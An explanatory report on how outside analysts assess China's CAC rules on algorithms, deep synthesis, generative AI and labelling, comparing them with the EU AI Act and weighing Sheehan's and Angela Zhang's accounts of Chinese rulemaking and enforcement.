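# How outside analysts assess the Cyberspace Administration of China's AI rules

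## What the CAC's rules require and how they differ from the EU AI Act

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) is China's internet regulator and has drafted most of the country's binding rules on artificial intelligence. Since 2021 it has issued separate regulations on recommendation algorithms, AI-made media, chatbots and other generative AI, and the labelling of AI output. Analysts outside China disagree about how to characterize these rules. Some think the agency writes rules quickly and corrects them as it learns. Others think the rules are strictly written but leniently enforced, and still others think they extend online censorship to a new technology. Analysts often compare the rules with the European Union's AI Act, the other large body of binding AI law.

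The CAC is unusual by Western standards because it is both a state office and a Communist Party office. It began in May 2011 as the State Internet Information Office. According to Lingua Sinica's *Cyberspace Administration of China*, it is now the executive arm of the Central Cyberspace Affairs Commission, a party body that Xi Jinping chairs, and the CAC's director, Zhuang Rongwen, is also a deputy head of the party's propaganda department. The commission got its present rank in a March 2018 reorganisation, according to *Behind the Facade of China's Cyber Super-Regulator* from DigiChina, a Stanford University project that translates and analyses Chinese technology policy. The CAC had policed online speech for years before it wrote its first AI rule, and some key terms in its AI rules come from that earlier work.

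### The four rules

The regulation on recommendation algorithms took effect on 1 March 2022. It targets apps that use algorithms to decide what people see, but its definition also covers search filters and dispatch systems, according to DigiChina's English translation, *Internet Information Service Algorithmic Recommendation Management Provisions* (2022). Providers must promote "mainstream" values in prominent places such as front pages and lists of trending searches. They must also let users switch off personalised recommendations, and they may not use customers' habits to charge unreasonably different prices.

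China's *Provisions on the Administration of Deep Synthesis Internet Information Services* (2022) took effect on 10 January 2023 and regulate "deep synthesis", the Chinese regulatory term for AI-made or AI-altered text, images, audio and video. According to the text in AGORA, an online archive of AI laws, providers must verify users' real identities before letting them publish, and must label content that might mislead the public. Providers of tools that edit faces or voices must prompt users to notify the person whose face or voice is being edited and get that person's consent.

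The Interim Measures, in force since 15 August 2023, cover generative AI services offered to the public in mainland China. They exempt companies, universities and research institutes that build or use generative AI without offering it to the public. The CAC added this exemption after consulting on a broader draft. In AGORA's translation, *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), providers must uphold "Core Socialist Values" and keep out prohibited content, such as incitement to subversion. They must also train on lawfully sourced data and take steps to prevent discrimination by ethnicity, sex, age and other traits.

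A separate labelling rule took effect on 1 September 2025. It implements the labelling duties of the three earlier regulations and comes with a mandatory national standard, as Inside Privacy's *China Releases New Labeling Requirements for AI-Generated Content* (2025) explains. AI-generated content must carry a label that people can see or hear and a hidden one in the file's metadata. The hidden label records the type of content, the provider's name or code and a content number, according to Linklaters' *China dual track AIGC labelling and latest AI regulatory development*. App stores must ask developers whether an app offers generative AI and then check its labelling materials, as Loeb & Loeb's *China's AI Labeling Measures and Mandatory National Standards Take Effect September 1* (2025) notes. A 2026 companion rule adds duties for chatbots that simulate a human personality.

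### The algorithm registry and the security assessment

One of the two procedures that connect these rules is filing with the algorithm registry, a government database that the 2022 regulation set up. A provider submits its name, the algorithm's type, where it is used, a self-assessment report and a short text for publication. If the filing is complete, the CAC or its provincial office has 30 working days to issue a filing number, which the provider then displays on its site or app.

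The security assessment comes from an older CAC regulation, issued in 2018, on online services in general, which DigiChina's *New Rules Target Public Opinion and Mobilization Online in China* (2018) translates. The provider assesses itself or hires someone to do it, and sends the report to the local cyberspace office and the police, who can order a repeat or inspect the premises. The assessment covers the provider's content-checking staff, user identity checks and logs, measures against unlawful information, protection of personal data, and arrangements for helping the police and state security, but very little of it concerns what an AI model can do.

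Both procedures apply to services with "public opinion properties" or "social mobilization capability", terms the AI rules don't define. The 2018 regulation lists forums, blogs, chat rooms, short videos, live streaming and similar services, plus any other service that offers a channel for public opinion or could incite people to particular activities. A chatbot that answers one person at a time doesn't obviously fit that list. In practice, regulators apply the duty to all public-facing AI services, including chatbots and image generators, according to *Understanding the Role of Algorithm Registers in AI Governance* (Pi, Li and Singh, 2026).

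Under the 2022 regulation, a provider files within ten working days of *starting* to provide the service, which makes the registry look like a notification after the fact. Only the security assessment report is clearly due before a service goes online. Yet Pi and colleagues classify the Chinese system as pre-market approval and describe launching without a filing number as illegal. The way the rules are applied in practice seems to explain the difference. Some app stores now require the number before they list an app. Large models also go through a second filing track, in which the company deals with its local CAC office in person, through rounds of consultation and testing, and hands over its data annotation rules, blocked keyword lists and test sets. Pi and colleagues found no explicit legal basis for this mix of online and in-person procedure. It is perhaps the hardest step in the Chinese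 system, but it is barely visible in the published regulations, so comparisons based only on the legal texts will understate it.

### Horizontal and vertical regulation

The usual terms for comparing China's AI rules with Europe's, "horizontal" and "vertical" regulation, come from *Lessons From the World's Two Experiments in AI Governance* (O'Shaughnessy and Sheehan, 2023), a commentary for the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank. Horizontal regulation is one comprehensive law covering AI's many impacts, while vertical regulation is a set of separate rules for particular applications or types of AI.

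The AI Act is mostly horizontal, meaning that one law covers many uses of AI. It sorts these uses into four tiers of risk. It bans a few outright, such as social scoring, and sets requirements before and after sale for "high-risk" uses such as hiring and law enforcement. It requires only transparency from systems such as chatbots and leaves the rest to voluntary measures. China's approach is mostly vertical, with separate rules for particular applications. Its rule on recommendation algorithms, for example, has a clause on delivery drivers' workload that would be irrelevant in a rule on face-swapping apps.

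O'Shaughnessy and Sheehan added that neither system is purely horizontal or purely vertical. The EU leaves the precise requirements to standards bodies, regulators and courts that work closer to each application, and China uses the registry as a horizontal tool across several vertical rules. Both qualifications have become more important since 2023. China's labelling rule cuts across three earlier regulations. The final AI Act has separate duties for providers of general-purpose models, the large models behind chatbots and many other products. Those duties are about as vertical as any of the CAC's rules, because they attach to a type of AI rather than to a use.

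### The two regimes on five points

The EU amended the AI Act in the summer of 2026, so any comparison has to use the amended version. Most of the Act now applies, but the rules for high-risk systems do not yet. The amendment, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them from 2 August 2026. According to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, they now start on 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and on 2 August 2028 for AI inside regulated products. The amendment also bans, from 2 December 2026, AI systems that make child sexual abuse material or sexual deepfakes of people without their consent.

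Under the EU AI Act, whether a duty applies depends mostly on the system's purpose or, for general-purpose models, on the model's breadth and power. In China, it depends on whether the public can use the service and whether the service could influence public opinion. The 2022 regulation also calls for grading services by risk, but public opinion properties come first in its list of criteria, ahead of the number of users and the importance of the data.

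Before launching a public chatbot, a Chinese provider must submit a security report and a model filing, and officials can delay the launch. The EU AI Act requires no such review for chatbots. Its pre-market requirements are for high-risk systems and don't apply until December 2027.

The stated aims of the Chinese and European rules overlap. The Interim Measures name national security and the public interest, then the lawful rights of citizens and organisations. The European Commission's *Safer and more transparent AI* (2026) lists health, safety, fundamental rights and democracy, alongside a single market and innovation. The main difference is that national security is a purpose of the Chinese rules but not of the European law.

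The CAC coordinates enforcement of China's AI rules, which it shares with the police, the industry ministry and, for recommendation algorithms, the market regulator. In the EU, the Commission's AI Office and national authorities enforce the AI Act. The AI Office can fine providers of general-purpose models up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). China's recommendation rule caps fines at 100,000 yuan, roughly €12,000, where no higher law sets a different penalty. That is negligible for a large company, which has much more to lose if its service is suspended or it is refused a filing number.

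The CAC can issue a new departmental rule with a few other ministries and without a legislative vote. The Interim Measures took about three months from draft to final text. The EU AI Act took more than three years, from the proposal in April 2021 to the Council's approval in May 2024. Its amendment took just over seven months, from the Commission's proposal on 19 November 2025 to the Council's adoption on 29 June 2026. Parliament passed the amendment on 16 June by 423 votes to 57 with 174 abstentions, as Agence Europe's *European Parliament gives final green light to simplification of EU rules* reported. The Commission said the amendment delayed requirements because the standards bodies had missed their August 2025 deadline, and without standards companies would not know how to comply. In 2023, O'Shaughnessy and Sheehan had called those standards a key piece of the Act.

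### One chatbot in Shanghai and Paris

Suppose a company has trained its own large language model and wants to open the same general-purpose chatbot to the public in both cities this month.

A company that offers an AI model in both China and the EU has duties about training data in each. In China, the data must come from lawful sources, using personal information generally requires consent, and data labelers need written rules and training. In the EU, the company must document the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). If the model is among the most advanced, the company must also address risks of large-scale harm, including help with chemical or biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. None of the four Chinese rules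 singles out the most capable models in this way.

In Shanghai, the chatbot counts as a service that could influence public opinion, so the company must complete a security assessment and submit the report before going online. It also submits the model to the local CAC office, with its blocked keywords and test questions, and revises it until the officials are satisfied. To file the algorithm, it provides its business licence, the identity documents of the person responsible for the algorithm, and a self-assessment on the CAC's template for generative AI. The company can't count on a launch date until this process is over. In Paris, the company checks whether the chatbot is a high-risk system under the EU AI Act. A general chatbot with no specified use in areas such as hiring or policing is not, so the company can launch it at any time without a registration number or a permit.

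The EU AI Act and the CAC's rules both require generative AI products to carry labels at launch. Under the EU AI Act, a product must tell users that they are talking to an AI, put machine-readable marks on what it generates, and visibly label deepfakes. The CAC's rules require visible labels and metadata, and also a filing number, a complaints channel and real-name checks on users who publish through the service.

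Suppose a user gets the chatbot to write prohibited content, such as a call to overthrow the government. In Shanghai, the company must stop the output, retrain or otherwise correct the model, and report to the authorities. It may also have to suspend the user. The AI Act has no equivalent duty about political speech. If the model showed a dangerous capability or manipulated people, the AI Office could demand documents, test the model, order corrections or impose a fine. The AI Office would supervise the chatbot, rather than a French authority, because the company built both the model and the chatbot. If the company had used another firm's model, the French authorities would normally supervise the chatbot. The amendment also keeps some fields, such as law enforcement and financial institutions, under national authorities even where one company makes both, according to the Council of the EU's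 *Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

A year later, employers in both cities start using the system in-house to screen job applicants. In Paris, the high-risk rules apply to this use from 2 December 2027. In Shanghai, the Interim Measures do not apply to the employers, because they are not offering the tool to the public. The EU's horizontal law thus covers a kind of case that China's vertical one does not, in which an individual has a lot to lose but public opinion is not at stake.

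### What the study of algorithm registers found

Companies' filings are mostly secret, so outsiders have had trouble judging what the registry does. Pi and colleagues compared it with the UK's Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, a public register of the algorithmic tools that government bodies use. They read the official documents behind both registers, including the templates and checklists for applicants, and compared the two systems on five dimensions, including legal basis and disclosure. Then they counted the published entries.

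By November 2025 the Chinese registry held 5,822 algorithms from 3,787 organisations. Generative AI services made up 67.3 percent of the entries, and technical support for generative AI another 20 percent. About three quarters of the organisations had registered a single algorithm, while Tencent had registered 33. DeepSeek's first entry dates from June 2024, seven months before the launch that made it famous. These figures come from the few fields the CAC publishes for each entry, which it releases in batches of Word documents with no search function. The British register had about eighty records by 2025, but anyone can search them and read them in full.

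China's registry gives regulators detailed information and a way to block a product, but it gives the public very little information. The UK's register gives the public a lot, but nobody verifies the records, and a tool can go into use without one. For a police tool that assesses the risk of domestic abuse, an impact assessment promised in the record had still not appeared by 2025. China's registry also serves industrial policy, as Shenzhen pays subsidies of up to one million yuan per registered algorithm.

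Part of the difference in strictness between the Chinese and British registries may reflect who is registering, since the Chinese one covers companies and the British one covers government departments. Pi and colleagues worked from public documents, so they could not see how Chinese officials check a technical filing, and they doubt that the officials can fully verify everything they collect. Their study is good evidence of how the Chinese registry is designed, but much weaker evidence of how well it works.

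### Rights and control

The common summary that Europe regulates AI to protect rights and China regulates it to keep control is largely right. Influence over public opinion triggers the Chinese requirements, the list of banned content starts with threats to the political system, and the security assessment covers a company's readiness to help the police. O'Shaughnessy and Sheehan add that some requirements are so vague that they mainly shift power from companies to regulators, who can then force whatever changes they wish.

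But the shorthand leaves out much of the text. Under the 2022 regulation, users can turn off recommendations, delete the tags an app has attached to them, and get an explanation when an algorithm significantly affects their interests. Platforms that dispatch work must protect workers' pay and rest. The regulation also has clauses on minors and the elderly. The Interim Measures bar providers from collecting unnecessary personal information and let people ask for theirs to be corrected or deleted.

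The off switch is one of the duties that the 2022 regulation backs with its own fine, while the duty to spread "positive energy" is not, so the penalty provisions don't really support the view that these clauses are just for show. The regulation sets no fine of its own for the clauses on workers and prices either, so officials have to rely on other laws to enforce them. The sceptics also have some evidence, since the final text dropped a draft ban on "discriminatory or biased user tags", although the Interim Measures added a duty against discrimination a year and a half later.

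The shorthand also overstates the AI Act's focus on rights, since the Act is a law about the internal market too. The EU has just postponed the Act's protections for job applicants screened by AI, while Chinese app users have been able to turn off algorithmic recommendations since 2022. This comparison is a little unfair to Europe, because the EU covers personal data and online platforms in other laws.

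The two regimes differ most clearly in how they treat the state's own use of AI. The Chinese rules give people rights against companies. The AI Act also limits what public authorities may do with AI, by banning social scoring and treating law enforcement as a high-risk use. None of the CAC's four rules contains a comparable limit.

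## Iterative rulemaking in Matt Sheehan's account

The CAC's regulation on recommendation algorithms requires apps to promote "mainstream" values and also protects the pay and rest of delivery riders. Matt Sheehan, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment who studies Chinese AI policy, tried to explain how such different duties ended up in one text in *China's AI Regulations and How They Get Made* (2023). He argued that officials write these rules quickly, with a lot of help from academics, journalists and companies, rather than simply receiving them from party leaders. When a rule turns out to be inadequate, they issue a new one, an approach Sheehan called iterative.

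### Reverse engineering and the policy funnel

In *Tracing the Roots of China's AI Regulations*, Sheehan (2024) breaks China's first two AI regulations into terms and duties, then searches earlier documents for the origin of each one. He calls this method reverse engineering. The phrase "algorithmic recommendation", for example, is unusual enough to trace through state newspapers. Between 2014 and 2016 it appeared once every couple of months, mostly in passing. From late 2016 it appeared more often, and many of the articles were about risks. Sheehan treats such counts as a rough measure of the party's interest. He also talked to people who had advised on the drafts.

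From this work he built a model with four layers, the "policy funnel". A regulation usually starts with a change in the real world, such as a new technology or business model. Xi Jinping's views and party ideology then determine whether the change counts as a problem, and what kind. In the "world of ideas", think tanks, academics, journalists and corporate lobbyists argue about what to do. Finally, the party and state bureaucracies draft the text and bargain over it. In Sheehan's account, proposals "pinball" between the layers rather than passing through them in a neat order, and the importance of each layer varies with the issue. This flexibility makes the model easy to fit to any past regulation, so its forecasts test it better than its explanations of existing rules do.

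Sheehan thinks that on AI, Xi sets the direction and can block what he dislikes, but does not write the rules. This differs from the common assumption among outside observers that Xi makes every important policy decision. State media often report when Xi has directed a policy, but they had not done so for the AI regulations. Xi's interventions also tend to be hard-line and uncompromising, unlike these regulations, and Sheehan could trace many of the provisions to think tanks and academics. In a 2018 speech, Xi said that AI must be safe, reliable and controllable, but he left the details to others.

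The first two of these reasons are fairly weak because they rely on what is missing from the public record, and because Xi chairs the party commission that the CAC works for. The provisions Sheehan traced to their origins are better evidence, at least for those clauses.

### From a news app to delivery riders

The regulation on recommendation algorithms goes back to Toutiao, a news app from ByteDance, which later created TikTok. By 2016 it was China's most popular news app, and an algorithm chose each user's stories. That December its founder, Zhang Yiming, told the business magazine *Caijing* that Toutiao did not need an editor-in-chief and should not try to teach its users values. On 23 December the *People's Daily*, the party's main newspaper, replied in an editorial that an era of algorithms needed editors-in-chief even more.

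From 18 to 20 September 2017, the newspaper's website ran an article a day against recommendation algorithms, and Toutiao in particular. The first blamed algorithms for the spread of vulgar content, and the second said they trapped readers in an "information cocoon". The third accused Toutiao of copyright violations and called on the government to improve its regulations.

The CAC punished Toutiao well before it issued rules on algorithms. In December 2017 the CAC's Beijing branch summoned Toutiao's managers, and two days later the app replaced its default social news feed with one that promoted the party's narratives. In April 2018 the CAC ordered app stores to block downloads of Toutiao for three weeks. According to Sheehan, the party's main objection was that Toutiao let an algorithm decide which stories to feature, when the party had always been able to hold a person responsible for that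 decision.

The CAC knew how to control content but had little expertise in AI. In early 2019 it asked the Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance, whose members include companies, universities and state institutes, to set up a technical committee on AI and online content. The committee held workshops with the large platforms and drafted a self-discipline pledge for them. By 2020 its draft requirements for news recommendation had become an official certification. Meanwhile, in December 2019, the CAC issued a broad regulation on online content that covered recommendation systems only as a side issue. A year later the party's Central Committee put recommendation algorithms and deepfakes on a long list of legal problems to deal with by 2025.

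None of this concerned workers. Then, in September 2020, the magazine *Renwu* published "Delivery Workers, Trapped in the System", which drew on years of research by Chinese labour sociologists. It described how the algorithms of Meituan and Ele.me, which together had 98 percent of the food delivery market, set delivery times so short that riders ran red lights and some of them died. The article went viral. Ele.me let customers choose to wait five more minutes, which many commentators dismissed as cosmetic. In July 2021 seven agencies, including the CAC, told platforms to stop using "the strictest algorithm" to set delivery times. The CAC's draft regulation in August included a clause protecting workers whose schedules and pay depend on algorithms, and this clause became Article 20 of the final text.

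Sheehan has unusually good evidence that the article and the outcry were the reason for the clause, because advisers who worked on the draft told him so. An engineering manager at one of the platforms told him that changing the algorithm had become a top priority. It is less clear that riders are better off, and Sheehan mentions anecdotal evidence that their work is still gruelling. The government was much less receptive to riders who organised themselves, and police often detained the leaders of their strikes.

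Tencent, the company behind WeChat, influenced the deep synthesis regulation in a different way. Officials had become worried about deepfakes after a face-swapped clip from a television drama went viral in February 2019. In May 2020 Tencent's research institute published a report that called it unscientific to use "deepfake" for all AI-generated content and proposed "deep synthesis" instead. The term had never appeared in Chinese state media. In January 2022 the CAC used it in the title of its draft, though Sheehan could not establish how it got there. The draft covered much more than face-swapping, including AI-written text. Tencent may have helped bring about a milder regulation that applied to more of its products.

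### What "iterative" means

In Sheehan's account, the CAC's rulemaking is iterative in three ways: the agency reuses tools from earlier rules, it changes drafts after criticism, and its officials learn by dealing with companies.

The texts of the rules are strong evidence of reuse. The deep synthesis regulation and the Interim Measures both rely on the algorithm registry from the recommendation rule. The translation in Geopolitechs' *China Rolls Out Interim Regulations on AI Human-Like Interaction Services* shows that the 2026 companion rule also requires providers to file with the registry. At first the registry only collected information, but officials made it more like a licence when chatbots became popular in 2023. That October, a standards body drafted specific tests. Less than 4 percent of each training dataset could be objectionable, and over 90 percent of the answers to sensitive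 prompts had to be acceptable.

It is harder to show that the CAC has learned. Sheehan cites a *Wall Street Journal* report on a meeting at which CAC officials understood so little about algorithms that ByteDance's representatives had to use metaphors. This is evidence that the officials had a lot to learn, but it doesn't show that they learned it. The 2023 draft standard is better evidence because it turned a vague demand for socialist values into percentages that a tester can check. But the CAC may consult more than a hundred outside experts on a single regulation, and it asks some of them to draft parts of the text, so the advisers may hold much of the new knowledge rather than the agency's own staff.

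### The generative AI draft of 2023

The Interim Measures are a test case for the claim that drafts change after criticism. The CAC signed its deep synthesis regulation on 25 November 2022, five days before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The regulation technically covered AI-written text, but its drafters had deepfakes in mind, and labels work less well for a chatbot's answers than for a fake video. On 11 April 2023 the CAC published a draft of the Interim Measures for comment. It required both training data and output to be "true and accurate". Companies probably could not comply, because they train language models on text from millions of websites and the models sometimes make things up. Chinese scholars and companies debated the draft in public, with much of the argument about how to keep control of content without crushing a new industry.

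The CAC and its partner agencies issued the final text in July. Providers now have to take effective measures to make output more accurate and reliable, but they don't have to guarantee that it is. The revision also added the exemption for non-public AI. In a note added to his 2023 paper, Sheehan called the new version "significantly less restrictive".

The draft changed after criticism, but the criticism may not have caused the changes. The CAC had published the draft alone, while seven departments issued the final text, including the National Development and Reform Commission, the state planning agency, according to 钟 (2026), in *破解AI治理难题，立法该如何发力？*, an article from China's *Procuratorate Daily*. According to Sheehan, drafts circulate among the ministries before and after the public comment period, and a ministry that signs can bring its own demands. He thinks, for example, that the market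 regulator got the clause on unfair competition into the recommendation rule. A planning agency that cared about growth could have softened the Interim Measures regardless of the public comments. Sheehan's first two papers do not settle which pressure mattered more, but he announced a third on this debate.

### The companion rule

The companion rule of 2026 is a better test, because Sheehan and a colleague said in advance what they expected to change. The CAC published the draft in late December 2025. In *China Is Worried About AI Companions. Here's What It's Doing About Them*, Singer and Sheehan (2026) identified the duty to get each user's consent before training a model on their conversations as a "prime candidate" for softening or removal, because almost all the companies train on such data. They also doubted that the CAC would apply such strict rules to every chatbot. They were right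 about both in the final rule, which the CAC and four other agencies issued on 10 April 2026 and which took effect on 15 July.

Geopolitechs compared the two versions, as did AI Safety in China's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*, a newsletter from the Beijing organisation Concordia AI. The main changes were these:

| Subject | Draft, December 2025 | Final rule, April 2026 | Change |
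|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | AI that simulates human traits and interacts emotionally | Only "continuous" emotional interaction, with exclusions such as customer service and work assistants | Looser |
| Training on users' conversations | Consent from each user | Consent only where the data are sensitive personal information | Looser |
| User talks of suicide or self-harm | A human takes over the conversation | The provider offers help and contacts a guardian or emergency contact | Looser |
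| Elderly users | No imitation of their relatives | No such ban | Looser |
| Virtual partners and relatives for minors | Guardian's permission needed | Complete ban | Tighter |
| Penalties | Mainly warnings and orders to correct | Fines, suspension of services and limits on new registrations | Tighter |

AI Safety in China also lists parental consent for users under 14 among the stricter provisions, but the consent requirement has become weaker for older teenagers. As Singer and Sheehan describe the draft, a guardian had to approve any minor's use of an "emotional companionship service". The rules now ban some services for minors, but a fifteen-year-old can use the rest without that approval.

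The CAC seems to have dropped duties that were expensive or hard to carry out at scale while making the protection of children stricter, a change that complaints from industry would not explain. Some of the criticism was about users rather than costs. The legal scholar Jeremy Daum had warned that a stranger suddenly joining a private conversation could make a suicidal user worse, and the final rule no longer requires a human takeover. But as in 2023, other ministries joined at the final stage, so it is hard to separate their influence from that of outside critics.

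Roeingh (2026) explains in *Love, Simulated* that European law handles the same product with several general laws. Italy's data protection authority fined the operator of Replika, a companion app, €5 million in April 2025 for a poor privacy notice and a lack of effective age checks. The AI Act's disclosure duty for chatbots also applies to companion apps. The Act bans manipulation too, but only where significant harm results or is reasonably likely, which is hard to prove when someone becomes dependent on a chatbot over many months. The strictest duties in the EU's Digital Services Act apply only to services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, far more than most companion apps have.

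On 17 September 2026 the European Commission proposed the EU KIDS Act, which would require providers to avoid features that simulate relationships and are likely to make minors emotionally dependent. Parents would control access for children under 13. The proposal covers only minors and still has to go through the EU's legislative process. China's rule also protects adults, and it took effect less than seven months after the first draft.

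### The national AI law

Sheehan's forecast of a national AI law has been less accurate. In 2023 he expected the separate rules to lead to a comprehensive "capstone" law, just as years of narrow internet rules had led to the Cybersecurity Law of 2017. In June 2023 the State Council, China's cabinet, had announced it would start preparing a draft that year. Sheehan thought a draft could appear in late 2023 or 2024 and that revisions would take another six to eighteen months. On that timetable the law would have been ready by about the middle of 2026.

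China still had no national AI law in early November 2026, according to *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026), a report from the Chinese business news outlet Caixin. An official of the planning agency had just promised to speed up work on one, and the State Council had made a similar commitment in its annual plan, published on 11 May. The national legislature's standing committee had a more cautious plan, which listed AI among projects that still needed research and drafting, with a review to follow if circumstances allowed, according to *我国提出加快人工智能健康发展立法，专家建议* (2026), an interview in the state newspaper *Legal Daily* (法治日报). Two articles in state media in April 2026 argued that the conditions for a systematic law were not ripe and that it would be too rigid for such a fast-changing technology.

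The forecast's timing was wrong, but a capstone law may still come. In the same interview, which China Daily's *AI governance calls for effective legislation* (2026) excerpts in English, the legal scholar Zhi Zhenfeng describes much the same sequence: targeted rules first, and a national law once conditions allow. He also wants to move the registry and the security assessment into higher-level law eventually. Without a date, however, the forecast cannot be proven wrong. The narrow rules may also work well enough to make a general law less urgent, since the agency can finish a rule on AI companions in under four months, while a statute takes years.

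Legal scholars at the China University of Political Science and Law and at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences have written their own versions of the law. The two drafts differ on liability for harm caused by AI, according to ChinaFile's *Are There Any Good Ideas for AI Governance?*. The university's draft makes providers of foundation models fully liable alongside the companies that use them, if the providers knew or should have known about the misuse. The academy's draft reverses the burden of proof for providers. It would also impose a penalty of at least twelve months' wages on companies that retaliate against employees who report safety concerns.

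Scholars at Nanjing University published a third draft on 9 April 2026. At 13 pages, it is less than half as long as the other two because it sets out principles and leaves the details to later regulations. Four of its articles constrain the state's use of AI, which the CAC's rules do not. A Zhejiang University draft followed in October.

### Unclear duties and closed doors

Much of the burden of iterative rulemaking falls on companies. When the registry opened, many of them did not know which algorithms it covered, and some had to make more than five filings for a single app. In Caixin's *浙大版人工智能法建议稿出炉 如何为AI划定法律边界* (2026), scholars say the Zhejiang draft responds to companies' complaints about duplicate compliance work, too many procedures before launch and heavy burdens on small firms.

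The companion rule caused similar trouble. On the day it took effect, Alibaba's Qianwen closed its companion service. ByteDance's Doubao, which has about 345 million monthly users, gave people three months to move their data to a sister app before deleting it. Roeingh notes that the meaning of "sustained emotional interaction" remains vague, so providers have had to draw their own line between general assistants and companions. Vagueness may not fully explain the closures. ByteDance directed its users to a dedicated companion app, which looks more like an effort to separate a regulated product from an unregulated one.

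Sheehan answers that Chinese regulators consider some confusion acceptable when the technology changes quickly. Technical standards can reduce that confusion. The tests for generative AI came months after the Interim Measures, but the labelling rule and its standard took effect on the same day in 2025. For AI companions, the legal scholar Hong Yanqing proposed a definition of emotional interaction that a standard could use. A conversation would qualify if it met two of three criteria: the system actively recognises emotions, the results affect its output, and it responds in a "structured empathetic style". In July 2026 providers were still deciding for themselves what counted as emotional interaction, so the standards have only partly solved the problem. A single general law would not necessarily be clearer, since standards for the EU AI Act have also been late.

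Sheehan's account may overstate how much outsiders matter. He says himself that most of the drafting happens behind closed doors, so researchers can read the magazine exposé and Tencent's report but can't attend the meetings where officials decide. Reverse engineering is also biased, because it starts from clauses in the final text and then looks for someone who proposed something similar. It leaves out the proposals that officials ignored, and with enough proposals, some will resemble the final text by chance.

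Sheehan found several possible sources for the algorithm registry. A Chinese law professor had called for such a registry in 2016, after a student died following bogus treatment he had found through an advertisement on the search engine Baidu. During the CAC's consultations, an expert had mentioned New York City's directory of government algorithms. Either could be the source, or the idea may have come from the registries that Chinese agencies already kept for websites and blockchains.

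The funnel does allow for the party's dominance, since Sheehan accepts that no proposal that contradicts Xi's expressed wishes will get anywhere. The rider clause also suited Xi's "common prosperity" campaign, which was then putting pressure on large platforms. Some evidence of outside influence doesn't depend on matching texts, including what the advisers told Sheehan about the rider clause and the history of China's privacy law, adopted in 2021. Zhang Xinbao, a professor at Renmin University, led a scholars' draft of that law in 2019 and then took part in the whole legislative process, according to ChinaFile. The leadership already wanted to act in both cases, so they are better evidence that outsiders can shape what a rule contains than that outsiders can get the party to regulate something it would otherwise have left alone.

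## Strictness and leniency in Angela Zhang's account

Sheehan's papers explain how Chinese officials write AI rules. Angela Huyue Zhang, a law professor who moved from the University of Hong Kong to the University of Southern California in 2024, focuses more on how strictly they treat companies, which can change a lot even when the rules don't. In her account, regulators leave an industry alone for years, crack down on it suddenly and then ease off. In 2024 she thought AI was in a lenient phase and would stay there until something went badly wrong.

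### The dynamic pyramid model

Zhang describes the cycle in *High Wire* (2024), a book on how China regulates its large internet companies. She calls her explanation the dynamic pyramid model. Its three features are hierarchy, volatility and fragility.

In a review of *High Wire*, Yan (2025) explains that the pyramid has four levels. Party leaders are at the top, and their legitimacy depends on economic growth, political stability and nationalism, which sometimes conflict. Ministries and agencies are on the second level. Their officials answer to their superiors and often coordinate badly. Tech companies, which grew by exploiting legal loopholes and courting officials, are on the third. Consumers and small businesses are at the bottom, with the least influence and weak protection.

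Zhang told Hendrix (2024), in *How China Regulates Tech*, that officials in this system do either very little or too much. As long as the leaders want an industry to grow, officials have little reason to get in its way, and problems pile up. News of these problems passes through several layers of officials, who lose or distort some of it, so the leaders often find out late. They then signal that they want action, and every agency tries to prove its loyalty, often by going too far. This scares investors and hurts the economy, but news of the damage also reaches the leaders late. Eventually they relax the pressure. Zhang calls these swings "volatility" and the tendency of well-meant interventions to backfire "fragility".

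### The crackdown of 2020 to 2022

Zhang's main example is Ant Group, Jack Ma's financial technology company. On 2 November 2020, four financial regulators published draft rules for online lenders. The next day, the authorities suspended Ant's share offering, two days before its launch. Ant presented itself as a tech company, which spared it from needing financial licences and raised its expected value to about $320 billion, more than JP Morgan's. Zhang thinks the regulators genuinely feared a bubble, although Ma had also attacked them in a public speech.

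About a week later the antitrust authority published draft guidelines for online platforms. On Christmas Eve it announced, in one sentence on its website, that it was investigating Alibaba, Ma's e-commerce company. The announcement did far more damage than the eventual penalty. Alibaba's shares fell more than 13 percent the next trading day, erasing over $100 billion in market value. Four months later the authority fined Alibaba $2.8 billion, the largest antitrust fine in China's history, and the shares rose 7 percent because investors were relieved.

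Regulators of banking, data security and education joined the campaign. It had wiped more than $1 trillion off the value of Chinese tech companies by the time the government signalled its end in early 2022, but Alibaba and Tencent still dominated the industry. Zhang saw few if any benefits when she spoke to Project Syndicate for *Chinese innovation, regulation and AI*. Private investors retreated from consumer technology, and government-backed funds took "golden shares" in subsidiaries of the big companies, which gave the state more control over content moderation and other business decisions.

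The years of inaction and the sudden swing fit Zhang's model well. It is less clear that late information caused the swing. By her account, the financial regulators took the matter to the leadership after Ma's speech, so the leaders may have tolerated risks they knew about until a billionaire challenged the state in public. Yan finds Zhang "quite diplomatic" about Xi Jinping's role in the crackdown. If Xi's sense of threat matters more than the flow of information, a crackdown on AI could come without an accident.

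### Why Zhang expected leniency on AI

In *The Promise and Perils of China's Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Zhang argues that the Chinese government is not committed to regulating AI strictly because it is so deeply involved in the industry. It invests in AI companies through state-backed funds, has supplied facial recognition companies with data, and is a major customer for their products. American restrictions on chip exports and a weak economy gave it further reasons to hold back in 2023. Harms such as discrimination, job losses and breaches of privacy had not yet threatened political stability.

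The evidence for the state as a supplier of data comes from facial recognition and applies poorly to chatbots, which need huge amounts of text. Zhang describes a shortage of good Chinese text and says that Baidu also trained its model on Wikipedia and Reddit. A stake in an industry can make a government slow to act, but it doesn't rule out a crackdown. Ant was also a national champion, and regulators still cracked down on it.

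Zhang uses the expressive function of law, an idea she takes mainly from the legal scholar Richard McAdams, to explain why the state would issue so many AI rules if it has weak reasons to be strict. People usually explain obedience to the law by fear of punishment or a sense of duty. McAdams added that a law can change behaviour by giving people information and coordinating them. For example, drivers keep to the right even when no police are around, because the rule lets them predict what other drivers will do.

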